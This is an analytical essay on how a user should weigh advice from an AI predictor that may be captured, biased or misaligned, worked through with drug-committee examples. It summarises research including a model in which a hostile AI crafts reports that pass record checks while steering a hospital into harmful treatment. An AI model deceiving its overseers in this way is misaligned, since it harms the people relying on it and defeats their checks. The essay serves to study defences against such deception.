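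This creates a trade-off between sources who are well informed and sources who are well understood. Suppose one source has a *π* of 4, but the observer knows little about their perspective, so *v* is 0.1. The noise variance is 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875. A source with half the expertise (*π* = 2) but a familiar perspective (*v* = 10) is a better choice, with a noise variance of 0.525. Sethi and Yildiz give the example of election polls, where people may learn more from a pollster whose biases they know than from one with a larger sample and unknown biases. But because *π* is squared in the second term, a source with enough expertise is the better choice even if their perspective is unfamiliar. If the first source's *π* rose to 10, their noise variance would fall to 0.2. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016) study a related choice between senders who differ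 in expertise and in how well their preferences match the receiver's, and identify conditions under which the receiver should choose the more expert sender.

Observers also learn about a source's perspective each time they read its opinion, which makes them more likely to choose it again. Sethi and Yildiz show that if observers start out knowing very little about one another's perspectives, everyone keeps the first source they chose, even when others are better informed. If they start out knowing enough, they eventually choose the best-informed source every time. A user could likewise keep using a familiar predictor when a better-informed one is available. But perspectives never change in Sethi and Yildiz's model. A new release of a predictor may have a new prior, and some of what the user learned about the old release would then no longer apply.

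### When someone may have captured the predictor

The shrinkage rule puts no limit on how much an extreme report can affect the committee's estimate. If the report's log-odds double, the committee's corrected log-odds rise roughly in proportion. This is because the rule assumes that slants follow a bell curve, which makes enormous slants extremely unlikely. But someone who controls a predictor can make it report whatever they like, so the committee may want to allow for the possibility that the answer has nothing to do with the drug.

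Suppose that the predictor answers only "safe" or "harmful". A clean predictor says "safe" for a share *t* of safe drugs and a share *f* of harmful ones. With probability *q*, someone has captured the predictor, and it says "safe" every time. The committee therefore hears "safe" about a safe drug with probability (1 − *q*)*t* + *q*, and about a harmful drug with probability (1 − *q*)*f* + *q*. The likelihood ratio of "safe" is

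((1 − *q*)*t* + *q*) / ((1 − *q*)*f* + *q*)

If *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05, a report of "safe" from a predictor known to be clean multiplies the odds of safety by 19. If there is a 10% chance that the predictor is captured, the same report multiplies the odds by 0.955/0.145, or about 6.6.

A report of "safe" can multiply the odds by at most 1/*q*, however accurate the clean predictor is. The ratio's numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and its denominator is at least *q* because a captured predictor calls every harmful drug safe.

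| Tampering probability *q* | Likelihood ratio of "safe" if *t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05 | Likelihood ratio of "safe" if *t* = 0.999, *f* = 0.001 | Ceiling 1/*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 999 | none |
| 1% | 16 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

A "safe" report from the more accurate version counts for more than fifty times as much as one from the less accurate version when the committee is sure the predictor has not been tampered with, but only one and a half times as much when the probability of tampering is 10%. Past a certain point, a builder who wants users to rely on favourable reports gains more by lowering *q* than by improving the predictor.

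A report of "harmful" keeps its full weight, because only a clean predictor ever reports it. The likelihood ratio in favour of harm is (1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*), or 19, for any value of *q* short of certain capture.

Asking the same predictor again doesn't raise the ceiling, because capture affects all its answers. Suppose the committee runs further independent trials of the drug and submits each one separately. Two verdicts of "safe" have a joint likelihood ratio of about 8.9, compared with 361 for a predictor that is certainly clean. Twenty in a row have a ratio of only 4.2, less than that of a single verdict. A clean predictor misses one safe drug in twenty, so even if the drug were safe, it would give twenty straight verdicts of "safe" only about 36% of the time, and such a run is therefore evidence of capture.

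### When the biased adviser adapts

A predictor that always outputs "safe" is a crude kind of biased adviser, whereas the stock analyst in Morgan and Stocken (2003), *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, chooses each message strategically. The investor doesn't know whether the analyst's incentives are aligned with their own. Any uncertainty about this, however slight, makes full revelation impossible. The model has equilibria with rating categories like those brokerages use. Under certain conditions, an analyst with aligned incentives can credibly convey unfavourable information but never favourable information.

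In the dose example, a representative with a bias of 0.04 wants a dose of at least 0.04 even if the best dose is zero. So if the committee hears a recommendation of 0.02, it can conclude that the representative isn't biased and believe the recommendation. Above 0.04, a biased representative could want to make any recommendation that an honest one would make. *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) criticises this equilibrium because the credible range reaches only from the lowest possible state to that state plus the bias. This range is narrow in most practical cases, and it disappears if the state has no lower limit, as with company earnings.

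The asymmetry between good and bad news also appears in Blanes i Vidal's alternative model. The investor believes the analyst is biased with probability *q*. An honest analyst always reports the truth, while a biased one inflates the forecast. The investor gives some weight to the literal forecast and the rest to the news that would have led a biased analyst to issue it. The weight on the literal forecast, called the message's credibility, depends on how common each kind of news is.

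Suppose *q* is 20%, and a biased analyst adds one standard deviation to the news. (In the model's equilibrium, biased analysts exaggerate more when the news is better, but a fixed amount is enough to show the effect.) A forecast two standard deviations above the consensus comes either from an honest analyst whose news is that good or from a biased one whose news is one standard deviation above. News of one standard deviation is about four and a half times as common as news of two, so credibility falls to 47%, and the investor expects news about 1.5 standard deviations above the consensus. A forecast one standard deviation below the consensus has a credibility of 95%, because a biased analyst would issue it only after much worse and rarer news. In equilibrium, the investor's response stops rising once a forecast passes a cutoff.

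Blanes i Vidal tests this on a large database of earnings forecasts. When analysts forecast earnings 10 cents above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it on average. When they forecast 10 cents below, actual earnings were 13 cents below. The share price rose by 0.15% on the day of the higher forecast and fell by 0.7% on the day of the lower one. A second comparison uses only good news, since investors might react more strongly to bad news for other reasons. The same optimistic forecast had no effect on the price if the analyst had usually been too optimistic in the past, and raised it by 0.27% otherwise.

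The capped ratio for the crude predictor therefore overstates how much a strategic adviser's reports can be trusted. A predictor that always reports "safe" doesn't respond to the committee's suspicion, so the committee can keep multiplying by 6.6. But a builder who can see which reports the committee still believes will shift the tampering towards those reports in the next release.

### Partial trust as a general rule

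The capture formula is a special case of a rule that Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, derive from a list of conditions on rational updating. Suppose somebody tells the user that a report comes from a method *σ*, which gives each report a known probability in each state. The user has trust *τ* in this claim and otherwise believes an alternative theory, *ρ*, of where the reports come from. The user then applies Bayes' rule as if the probability of each report were

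*τσ* + (1 − *τ*)*ρ*

If *τ* is 1 − *q* and the alternative theory is that the predictor always reports "safe", this gives the formula above. Noor and Yang give a similar example, in which a strategic sender announces the same method as a truthful one but always sends the favourable signal, to influence people who take that signal at face value.

Their argument for the rule starts from a set of conditions on choices that describe ordinary Bayesian updating. One condition is that only relative likelihoods matter, so making a report ten times rarer under every hypothesis should not change its effect on beliefs. They show that if this condition is dropped and the rest are kept, only the partial-trust rule remains. A user who doubts a predictor but accepts the other conditions can therefore choose *τ* and *ρ*, but not the form of the discount.

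The dropped condition is reasonable only for someone who trusts the source completely. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money. The reader worries about the sender if it is a relative, but suspects a scam if it is an acquaintance, who would hardly ever ask. The same thing happens with predictors. Suppose a strict predictor clears only 9.5% of safe drugs and 0.5% of harmful ones. Its "safe" should multiply the odds by 19, just as a "safe" from the predictor with rates of 95% and 5% does. But if there is a 10% chance that someone has captured the strict predictor, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.8, because a captured predictor would then be the source of nearly every "safe" about a harmful drug and more than half of those about safe drugs.

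The user's trust also changes with each report. If the committee thinks 80% of new drugs are safe, a verdict of "safe" raises the probability of capture from 10% to about 13%. If it thinks only 20% are safe, the same verdict raises it to 33%.

Suspicion also distorts the committee's beliefs when the predictor is clean. A committee that starts at 80% and fully trusts a clean predictor stays at 80% on average, because the good and bad reports balance out. If it assigns a 10% probability to tampering, it ends up at about 78% on average, because it discounts the good reports but not the bad ones. If it assigns 20%, the average is about 76%. Noor and Yang show that the direction of this drift depends only on the announced method and the alternative theory, while the level of trust determines its size. Here, the drift is towards refusing drugs, whatever the committee's prior.

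Noor and Yang point out that the rule applies only when the alternative theory stays the same as the announced method varies. This assumption fails for a strategic sender who wants the receiver to believe in one state, because that sender will switch to the other signal if the announced method reverses what the signals mean. Noor and Yang also note that an announcement may be evidence about whether to trust the sender. If a builder claimed that a predictor was right 99.9% of the time, a committee might reasonably become more suspicious, and *τ* would then depend on *σ*.

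### Tampering with some reports and not others

In the capture model, either all of a predictor's reports are worthless or none are. Tampering might instead affect a random share of them. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a learner who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The learner sees the results an expert gets but not which options the expert chose, and assumes that each result comes from the best option. In one version, based on a model of contaminated data from robust statistics, an adversary supplies some of the results to make the learner settle on the worst belief. Once the share of bad results passes a threshold that depends on the problem, the learner becomes "confidently wrong", and more data doesn't help.

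Suppose the drug committee takes the verdicts at face value, so that each "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by 19 and each "harmful" divides them by 19. If a drug is harmful, an untampered verdict is "safe" 5% of the time. The committee drifts towards certainty that the drug is safe if more than half of the verdicts are "safe", which happens once tampering affects more than about 47% of them. Below that threshold, enough verdicts will bring it to the truth, although more slowly than without tampering.

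Random tampering is therefore much less harmful in the long run than capture. If tampering affects each verdict independently with a known probability of 10%, one "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 6.6, as before, but two together have a ratio of 43, and the ratio keeps growing with further verdicts. If there is a 10% chance that someone has captured the whole predictor, the ratio can never exceed 10, however many verdicts it gives. A slanted prior is closer to capture, since it pushes every answer about new drugs the same way.

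Jarne Ornia and colleagues also propose that the learner start with a range of possibilities for how the expert chooses, instead of fixing the expert's reliability in advance. The learner updates these possibilities together with its beliefs about the options, so a surprising result counts partly as evidence about the options and partly as evidence about the expert. The exact calculation is generally intractable, so they approximate it with a weighted sample of possibilities.

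Their learner has two advantages over the committee. It can try the options itself and compare its results with the expert's. It can also assume that the expert always follows the same policy and can choose which real options to draw results from, but can't fabricate the results. Someone who decides which genuine trials go into a predictor's training data fits this description fairly well, but someone who sets its prior doesn't, since the prior can produce almost any probability. A committee that has only the predictor's reports can't tell whether the predictor has been captured or the drugs have all been safe. To find out, it would need to learn how some of the drugs turned out.

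### What if the user can't put a number on the suspicion?

All of these rules need inputs that a user may not have. A committee might worry about tampering but be unable to say whether *q* is 2% or 20%. It could reasonably object that any figure it chose would be arbitrary, and that a precise formula would only hide this.

The committee can start with a range for *q*. Suppose it is confident only that *q* lies between 1% and 20%. A verdict of "safe" from the predictor with rates of 95% and 5% then multiplies the odds of safety by between 4 and 16. If the committee initially puts the probability of safety at 80%, the verdict raises it to between 94% and 98%. Both figures are above its bar of 90%, so it doesn't need to know more about *q*. If it starts at 50%, it ends up between 80% and 94%, so the uncertainty about *q* matters. Even then, it needs to know only whether *q* is low enough to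 bring the probability above 90%.

A committee willing to assign probabilities to the possible values of *q* can use their probability-weighted average, because the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio are both linear in *q*. If 1% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 10.5% and the likelihood ratio is 6.4. This is well below 10, the midpoint between the two cases' ratios of 16 and 4, because most false "safe" verdicts come from the 20% case.

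A committee can also hardly avoid having a *q*. If it accepts the report as it stands, it is acting as if *q* were zero, and if it ignores every "safe", it is acting as if *q* were 1. Suppose a committee refuses to name a figure, but says that a verdict of "safe" would move it from 80% to 95%. That is a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which implies a *q* of about 16% if its worry is that a captured predictor always says "safe". Noor and Yang prove more generally that if a user's choices satisfy their conditions, and some announced method would leave the user's beliefs unchanged, those choices determine a single level of trust. Even if the user can't state the number, it can be worked out from how they would respond to different methods.

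The objection is stronger against the alternative theory than against *q*. The ceiling of 1/*q* assumes that a captured predictor would say "safe" about the harmful drug being considered. If it would do so for only a tenth of harmful drugs, the ceiling is ten times higher. Somebody who wants to sell one company's drugs may leave every other answer alone, since unnecessary errors make the tampering easier to detect. The committee should then discount "safe" heavily for that company's drugs and hardly at all for the rest. It should use the probability that someone has tampered with the predictor in a way that would produce this answer, rather than the probability of any tampering. That may be easier to judge, because the committee can ask who would profit from the drug's approval and whether they had access to the predictor.

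The discount depends on the likely direction of tampering as well as its probability. A rival manufacturer might want the predictor to report "harmful". Noor and Yang show that a user with several alternative theories can replace them with a single theory, their average weighted by trust. If the committee divides a 10% suspicion equally between a captor who always wants "safe" and one who always wants "harmful", the captured predictor behaves on average like a coin toss, and each verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. Compared with the case where any captor would want "safe", the ratio for "safe" rises from 6.6 and the ratio for "harmful" falls from 19.

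A committee that can't put any upper limit on *q* can still learn from a "harmful" verdict if it is sure that tampering only favors "safe". In the worst case, a "safe" verdict provides no evidence, but a "harmful" verdict still multiplies the odds of harm by 19, because only a clean predictor would give it. If the committee can limit neither the probability of tampering nor its direction, then in the worst case neither verdict provides any evidence.

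## At what level of suspicion does advice lose its value?

Discounting a suspect report gives the committee a better estimate, but the report is worth asking for only if it could change the decision. The *value of advice* is the payoff the committee expects if it hears the report before choosing, minus the best payoff it can expect without it.

### The break-even point

Suppose again that four in five new drugs are safe, that approving a safe one gains 1, and that approving a harmful one loses 9. If the committee approved every drug, it would gain 0.8 and lose 1.8 per drug on average, so without advice it refuses them all and gets 0.

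It then consults a predictor that makes no mistakes when clean and always says "safe" when captured, and it approves every drug that the predictor calls safe. It now approves all the safe drugs, whoever controls the predictor, which is worth 0.8 per drug considered. It approves a harmful drug only if someone has captured the predictor, which costs 9 × 0.2 × *q* on average. The value of the advice is therefore

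0.8 − 1.8*q*

With a 10% chance of capture, the advice is worth 0.62 per drug. Its value falls to zero when *q*, the chance of capture, reaches 4/9, or about 44%. Above that, the value stays at zero because the committee should refuse every drug whatever the expert says.

The committee can therefore think the predictor almost as likely to be captured as not and still gain by listening, because most of the drugs are safe and even a captured predictor is right four times in five. If the loss from approving a harmful drug is 99 instead of 9, the value of the advice is 0.8 − 19.8*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is about 4%. Each percentage point of suspicion then removes about a quarter of the value of a clean predictor, compared with about 2% when the loss is 9.

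The general threshold follows from the same comparison. Call the loss from a harmful drug divided by the gain from a safe one the *cost ratio*. If *p* is the prior probability of safety, following the predictor pays as long as *p* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *q* × cost ratio. The two are equal when

*q* = prior odds of safety ÷ cost ratio

The cost ratio is also the odds the committee needs before it approves, so a committee that starts at 4 to 1 and needs 9 to 1 must hear a report that multiplies its odds by at least 9/4. A "safe" verdict can multiply the odds by at most 1/*q*, so the advice becomes useless when 1/*q* falls to the multiple the committee needs.

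| Prior probability of safety | Loss from a harmful drug | Value if certainly clean | Value at *q* = 10% | Value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 44% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 80% | 99 | 0.8 | 0 | 4% |
| 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 100% |

Ordinary errors lower the threshold further. If a clean predictor misjudges 5% of safe drugs and 5% of unsafe ones, the threshold for a loss of 9 falls only from 44% to 40%. For a loss of 99, the advice is worthless even if the committee is certain the predictor is clean, because a "safe" verdict multiplies the odds that a drug is safe by 19, and the committee needs them multiplied by nearly 25.

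The value of advice declines steadily in these cases because a captured predictor always behaves the same way. But if a sender designs the reporting method for its own ends, a small loss of credibility can make persuasion collapse suddenly.

### When only a warning can change the decision

The last row of the table has no threshold below certainty. If a harmful drug costs only 1, the committee would approve every drug without advice and gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. With the predictor, it still approves all the safe drugs, and it approves a harmful one only if the predictor is captured, so it expects 0.8 − 0.2*q*. The difference is

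0.2(1 − *q*)

This is positive at every *q* below 1. A "safe" verdict makes no difference to this committee, which would have approved the drug anyway. Only a "harmful" verdict can change its decision, and a captured predictor never gives one. Even if the committee is 90% sure the predictor is captured, it should still refuse a drug that receives a "harmful" verdict, although such verdicts will be rare.

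The results for the two committees reverse if the likely captor is a rival manufacturer who wants every drug refused. For the committee facing a loss of 9, the advice is then worth 0.8(1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is below 1, because only a clean predictor would return "safe". For the committee facing a loss of 1, it is worth 0.2 − 0.8*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is 25%. The same level of suspicion can therefore make advice worthless to one committee and leave it useful to another. Suspicion does most damage when the suspected tamperer wants the verdict that would move the committee away from its default.

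### Two ways to be harmed by a suspect adviser

In all of these cases the value of advice can fall to zero but not below it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general for free evidence, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out his proof. The proof compares two ways of combining the same numbers. Without the report, the committee must choose one action for all the drugs, whereas with it the committee can choose the best action for each verdict and is still free to choose the same action for both.

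For example, suppose *q* is 20% and the loss is 9. Approving the drugs called "safe" adds 0.8 − 0.36 = 0.44 to the expected payoff, approving those called "harmful" adds −1.44, and refusing either group adds 0. A committee that hears the verdict can therefore approve the first group and refuse the second, for an expected payoff of 0.44. Without the verdict, its best choice is to refuse everything for a payoff of 0, since approving everything gives −1. Choosing the best action for each verdict can never give a lower expected payoff than choosing one action for all verdicts. The two payoffs are equal only when the same action is best for every verdict, as happens here once *q* passes 4/9 and refusing is always best.

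Others saw this before Good. Torsell describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a closely related argument that the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and a proof by L. J. Savage in 1954.

The theorem calculates the expected payoff from the listener's own probabilities, so its guarantee doesn't hold if those probabilities are wrong. Suppose the committee thinks *q* is 5%, but someone has captured 60% of predictors like this one. The committee follows the advice and expects to gain 0.71 per drug, but on average it loses 0.28, so it would have done better without the predictor. If the committee instead thinks *q* is 60% when it is 5%, it refuses every drug and misses a gain of 0.71 per drug, but it is no worse off than it would be with no predictor.

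Justified suspicion can lower the value of advice, but only as far as zero, while too little suspicion can lead to a net loss. Misjudging *q* does no harm if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the threshold. A committee that thinks *q* is 5% when it is 30% will gain less than it expects, but it is still right to follow the advice, which gains 0.26 per drug. When the loss is 99, the committee has far less room for error. If it thinks *q* is 1% when it is 10%, it expects to gain 0.6 per drug but loses about 1.2.

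Good's proof also makes assumptions that a user may not meet. It assumes that the listener learns the evidence for certain, though *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to listeners who update on uncertain information. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's general conclusion clearly false and examines what the proof presupposes. One presupposition, that listening does not change the facts, is doubtful for users of AI predictors. Once a committee is known to rely on a predictor, manufacturers have a reason to tamper with it, so a *q* estimated beforehand may be too low.

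The guarantee can also fail for a user who can't settle on a single *q*. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible theories of how such people should decide. For example, suppose the committee that loses only 1 on a harmful drug, and would approve without advice for an expected 0.6, can't put any limit on *q* or rule out a captor who reverses every answer. If the report is "harmful", the drug may well be harmful. If the report is "safe", the answer may have been reversed, so the drug may still be harmful. A committee that judges each option by its worst case will refuse after either report and get 0. Since it can foresee this, it would do better not to read the report.

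How serious this is depends on whether the committee can commit to a plan. If it could, it would compare whole plans before hearing the report. Approving regardless of what the predictor says guarantees an expected 0.6, while approving only after "safe" could lose 0.2 if the answers are reversed. The committee would choose the first plan, and the report could not harm it. The paper acknowledges that its approach to sequential decisions is likely to make its result controversial.

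### How much influence to grant

So far the committee has either listened to the predictor or ignored it, but it could also limit how many decisions the predictor can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) works out how strict that limit should be when the AI might be hostile. In the model, a hospital knows from its records what share of its patients benefit from a risky treatment, and it wants the AI to identify those patients.

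The hospital chooses what the AI sees. It might add one attribute to the records, such as the timing of a patient's heart arrhythmias or their eating habits. The hospital knows how common the attribute is, but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI has that information and reports how the need varies with the attribute. The hospital then treats every group in which the reported share of patients needing treatment is at least half. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly, loses 1 for each patient it treats by mistake, and gets 0 for each patient it leaves untreated. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one chooses its report to make the hospital's total as low as possible.

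The hospital's only defence is that the AI's report has to match the records. If 40% of patients need the treatment, the shares the AI reports for each group must average to 40%, or the hospital would know the AI was lying.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits them all into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the AI reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the records. The hospital treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If the hospital had shown the AI nothing, it would have treated nobody and got 0.

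The records limit how many patients the AI can say need treatment, but they don't determine which ones. The drug committee would have the same problem if it checked a batch of a hundred verdicts against its knowledge that four in five drugs are safe. A captured predictor that called all hundred drugs safe would fail the check. To pass, it must call twenty harmful. If it picks those twenty at random, the committee will on average approve 64 safe drugs and 16 harmful ones and lose 80 in total, which is not much better than the 100 it would lose by approving every drug.

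The hospital can protect itself better by choosing an attribute that picks out fewer patients, slightly less than 20% of them. The remaining group is then more than 80% of the total. Even if it included everyone who needs treatment, they would make up less than half of it, so no report that matches the records can persuade the hospital to treat that group. The AI now controls the treatment of only the small group, and the most it can gain or lose for the hospital is about 0.2 per patient. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point, and the two extremes the trust point and the distrust point.

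| Policy when 40% need treatment | Share of patients isolated | Best case | Worst case | Best policy if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The last column comes from weighting the two cases. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that the weight on the worst case, *q*, can stand for the probability that the AI is misaligned. Trust is then worth 0.4(1 − *q*) − 0.6*q*, or 0.4 − *q*, and the hedge is worth 0.2 − 0.4*q*. The two are equal when *q* is one-third, and the hedge is worth zero when *q* is one-half.

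The hedge point exists only when between one-third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. If 30% do, a misaligned AI can't get the larger group treated under any policy worth considering, so each extra patient the AI can influence adds as much to the best case as it takes from the worst. A hospital that judges policies by the weighted average of the two cases should trust the AI fully if *q* is below one-half, and otherwise show it nothing. The policies in between suit a hospital that limits the harm it will accept. For example, if it is willing to mistreat at most 10% of patients, it can reveal an attribute that isolates 10% of them.

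When the records divide patients into several groups, the hospital stops trusting the AI's advice one group at a time. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65% of patients in one group need treatment and 52% in the other. By their formula, the hospital should start to hedge in the first group when *q* reaches 12.5%, and in the second only at about 48%. Hedging loses more in the second group, because the AI can then affect only 4% of the patients there, compared with 30% in the first.

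In an extension of the model, the hospital also knows something about how informative an attribute could be, so it can choose attributes for which every group is sure to contain some patients who need treatment. If 30% of patients need treatment and *q* is 50%, the best choice isolates about 16% of patients, all of whom may need treatment, and leaves the rest in one block where at least 16% need it. A misaligned AI can no longer direct the hospital to a group in which nobody benefits, so its lies do less damage. Partial disclosure is now the best policy when *q* is between 35% and about 71%, while in the basic model the hospital shuts the AI out at 50%. Fudenberg and Liang therefore advise revealing attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and pooling everyone else.

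Fudenberg and Liang's worst case combines a hostile AI with a misleading attribute. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute isolates exactly those patients. The most harm a hostile AI could then do is persuade the hospital to treat nobody, because the records rule out treating the other 75%. The hospital loses 0.25 per patient only if the isolated group contains nobody who needs treatment. Reading *q* as the probability of misalignment therefore assumes that the attribute is helpful whenever the AI is friendly and misleading whenever it is hostile, though there is no obvious reason for the two to go together. They list this among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed.

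The worst case also leaves out ordinary motives. A manufacturer who slants a predictor wants sales, and doesn't mind if the drugs are safe. A captor who wanted to hurt the committee would reverse every verdict, and the value of advice in the first drug example would then be 0.8 − 2.6*q*, which reaches zero at *q* = 31% instead of 44%. A committee that assumes a captor is hostile when he only wants sales will give up useful advice too early. Fudenberg and Liang treat the AI as either fully aligned or fully hostile. They also treat the decision as a single event, which leaves out what a user could learn from hidden tests or a track record.

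### Handing over the decision

With a biased human expert, the committee may do best to let the expert decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by communicating with them, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

In the dose example, if the representative sets the dose, the committee's squared error is *b*², which is usually less than the squared error caused by the vagueness of cheap talk. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, finds that delegation is better than cheap talk in this game whenever cheap talk conveys any information.

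| Bias | Ignoring the expert | Cheap talk | Handing over the decision | Handing it over with a cap of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0833 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.12 | 0.0833 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.35 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1225 | 0.0653 |

The representative's advice is worthless at a bias of *b* = 0.25, but letting them choose the dose is still better than ignoring them until *b* reaches 1/(2√3), or about 0.289. If the committee caps the dose, an idea Ottaviani takes from earlier work by Holmström, this remains true until *b* reaches 0.5. The committee gains by giving up the power to correct the dose, because if it kept that power it would use it, and the representative would go back to exaggerating.

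The result depends on the kind of decision. According to *Accept or Reject*, when an uninformed principal can only accept or reject, informative cheap talk and delegation lead to the same outcome. The drug committee's first problem was of this kind. If the representative wants approval for any drug that is at least 85% likely to be safe, the same drugs pass whether the representative decides or the committee follows the advice. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that the ranking reverses if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. The hospital does something similar when it chooses what the AI sees.

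*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) considers an agent who shares the principal's preferences but starts from different beliefs and decides how much to investigate. The difference in beliefs biases the result. The principal's best choice is an agent who starts out less certain than the principal about what to do, because such an agent investigates more. The best choice is the same whether the agent makes the decision or only recommends one. For a user who can choose between predictors, this favours one with a flatter prior than the user's own, provided that it looks for evidence as the agent in the paper does.

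The committee can decide how much to delegate without knowing which doses are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who has no idea how the state is distributed and wants to limit the worst expected loss in any state. If the principal must offer a fixed set of options, it should delegate fully when the expert's bias *b* is at most 0.5, and otherwise choose the action itself. It can do better by drawing the set of options at random. At a bias of 0.5, the best random rule cuts the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. This rule always offers a low default, never offers the actions just above it, and sometimes offers a range of higher actions. It remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias.

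But in that model the agent's bias is always upwards and has a known limit, while a committee that suspects tampering knows neither its direction nor its size. If the bias is uncertain, the expected loss from handing over the decision is the average of *b*², so a small chance of a very large bias can account for most of that loss. Ottaviani shows that even uncertainty about the direction alone can reverse the ranking. If the expert is equally likely to want the dose too high or too low by *b*, the committee can take a recommendation at face value, because the errors cancel out on average, as long as the recommendation is between *b* and 1 − *b*. Cheap talk then does as well as capped delegation, and better than handing over the decision without limits.

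A hostile predictor is a worse problem. Suppose a clean predictor would set exactly the right dose, and a hostile one would set whichever end of the scale is further from it. The hostile predictor's expected squared error is 7/12, seven times the 1/12 from always choosing 0.5. If the chance of hostility is above one in seven, handing over the decision is worse than never asking. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the committee has given up the right to choose after hearing the report. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about AI systems in general. Delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational with moderate misalignment if the AI is accurate enough.

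The committee can also let the predictor choose the dose within limits. If the chance of hostility is one in seven, letting the predictor set any dose gains nothing on average, but limiting it to doses from about 0.28 to 0.72 cuts the expected squared error from 0.083 to about 0.047. A hostile predictor can then do much less damage, while a clean one can still set the right dose for nearly half of the drugs and get closer than a dose of 0.5 would for the rest. The best range narrows as the chance of hostility rises, and at one-half it contains only the dose 0.5.

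## What if whoever shapes the predictor must announce a method in advance?

The committee could also demand that the builder publish how the predictor works before the first drug arrives and not change it afterwards. A builder who complies can no longer lie about a particular drug, but can still choose what the method reveals, and that choice can benefit them almost as much as lying.

### How an honest investigation convicts the innocent

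In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), the judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

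Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is therefore guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

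The judge reasons correctly and knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. But Bayes' rule only requires her estimates of the probability of guilt to average 30% across all cases, and the prosecutor can choose how they vary from case to case. In 40% of cases she becomes certain of innocence, and in the other 60% she is exactly at her threshold for convicting. The prosecutor loses no convictions by making her certain, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. She decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

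The drug committee is in the same position. Four in five drugs are safe, and the committee needs to be 90% sure that a drug is safe before approving it. A builder who wants approvals can announce a predictor that labels every safe drug "safe", along with four in nine harmful ones. A drug with this label is safe with probability 90%, so the committee approves about 89 drugs in 100. Averaged over all the drugs, it gains 0.8 from approving safe ones and loses 0.8 from approving harmful ones, so it does no better than if it had refused them all.

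### What a published prior leaves open

A builder can steer the committee only if different trial results lead to the same report. This happens when the predictor answers only "safe" or "harmful", or when it has a narrow hypothesis space. Publishing a prior isn't enough by itself, because the committee can divide a known prior out of the reported odds.

Suppose the builder announces that the predictor leaves out slow liver damage, so the committee knows it will report 94% whatever the trial shows. Suppose also that this committee loses only 3 on a harmful drug, so it approves a drug only if the chance that it is safe is at least 75%. Without advice, it would approve every drug, for an expected gain of 0.2 each. A predictor that included slow harm would report 50% for the 16% of drugs with late injuries and 86% for the rest. The committee would refuse the first group and gain an average of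 0.36 per drug. Even though the committee knows about the omission, it gains 0.16 less per drug, and the builder gets approval for every drug instead of 84% of them.

How much a builder wants to hide depends on their goal. The representative in the dose example, who wants a somewhat higher dose for every drug, would do best to commit to full honesty. But a sender who wants every drug approved gains from being vague.

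### When the announced method might not run

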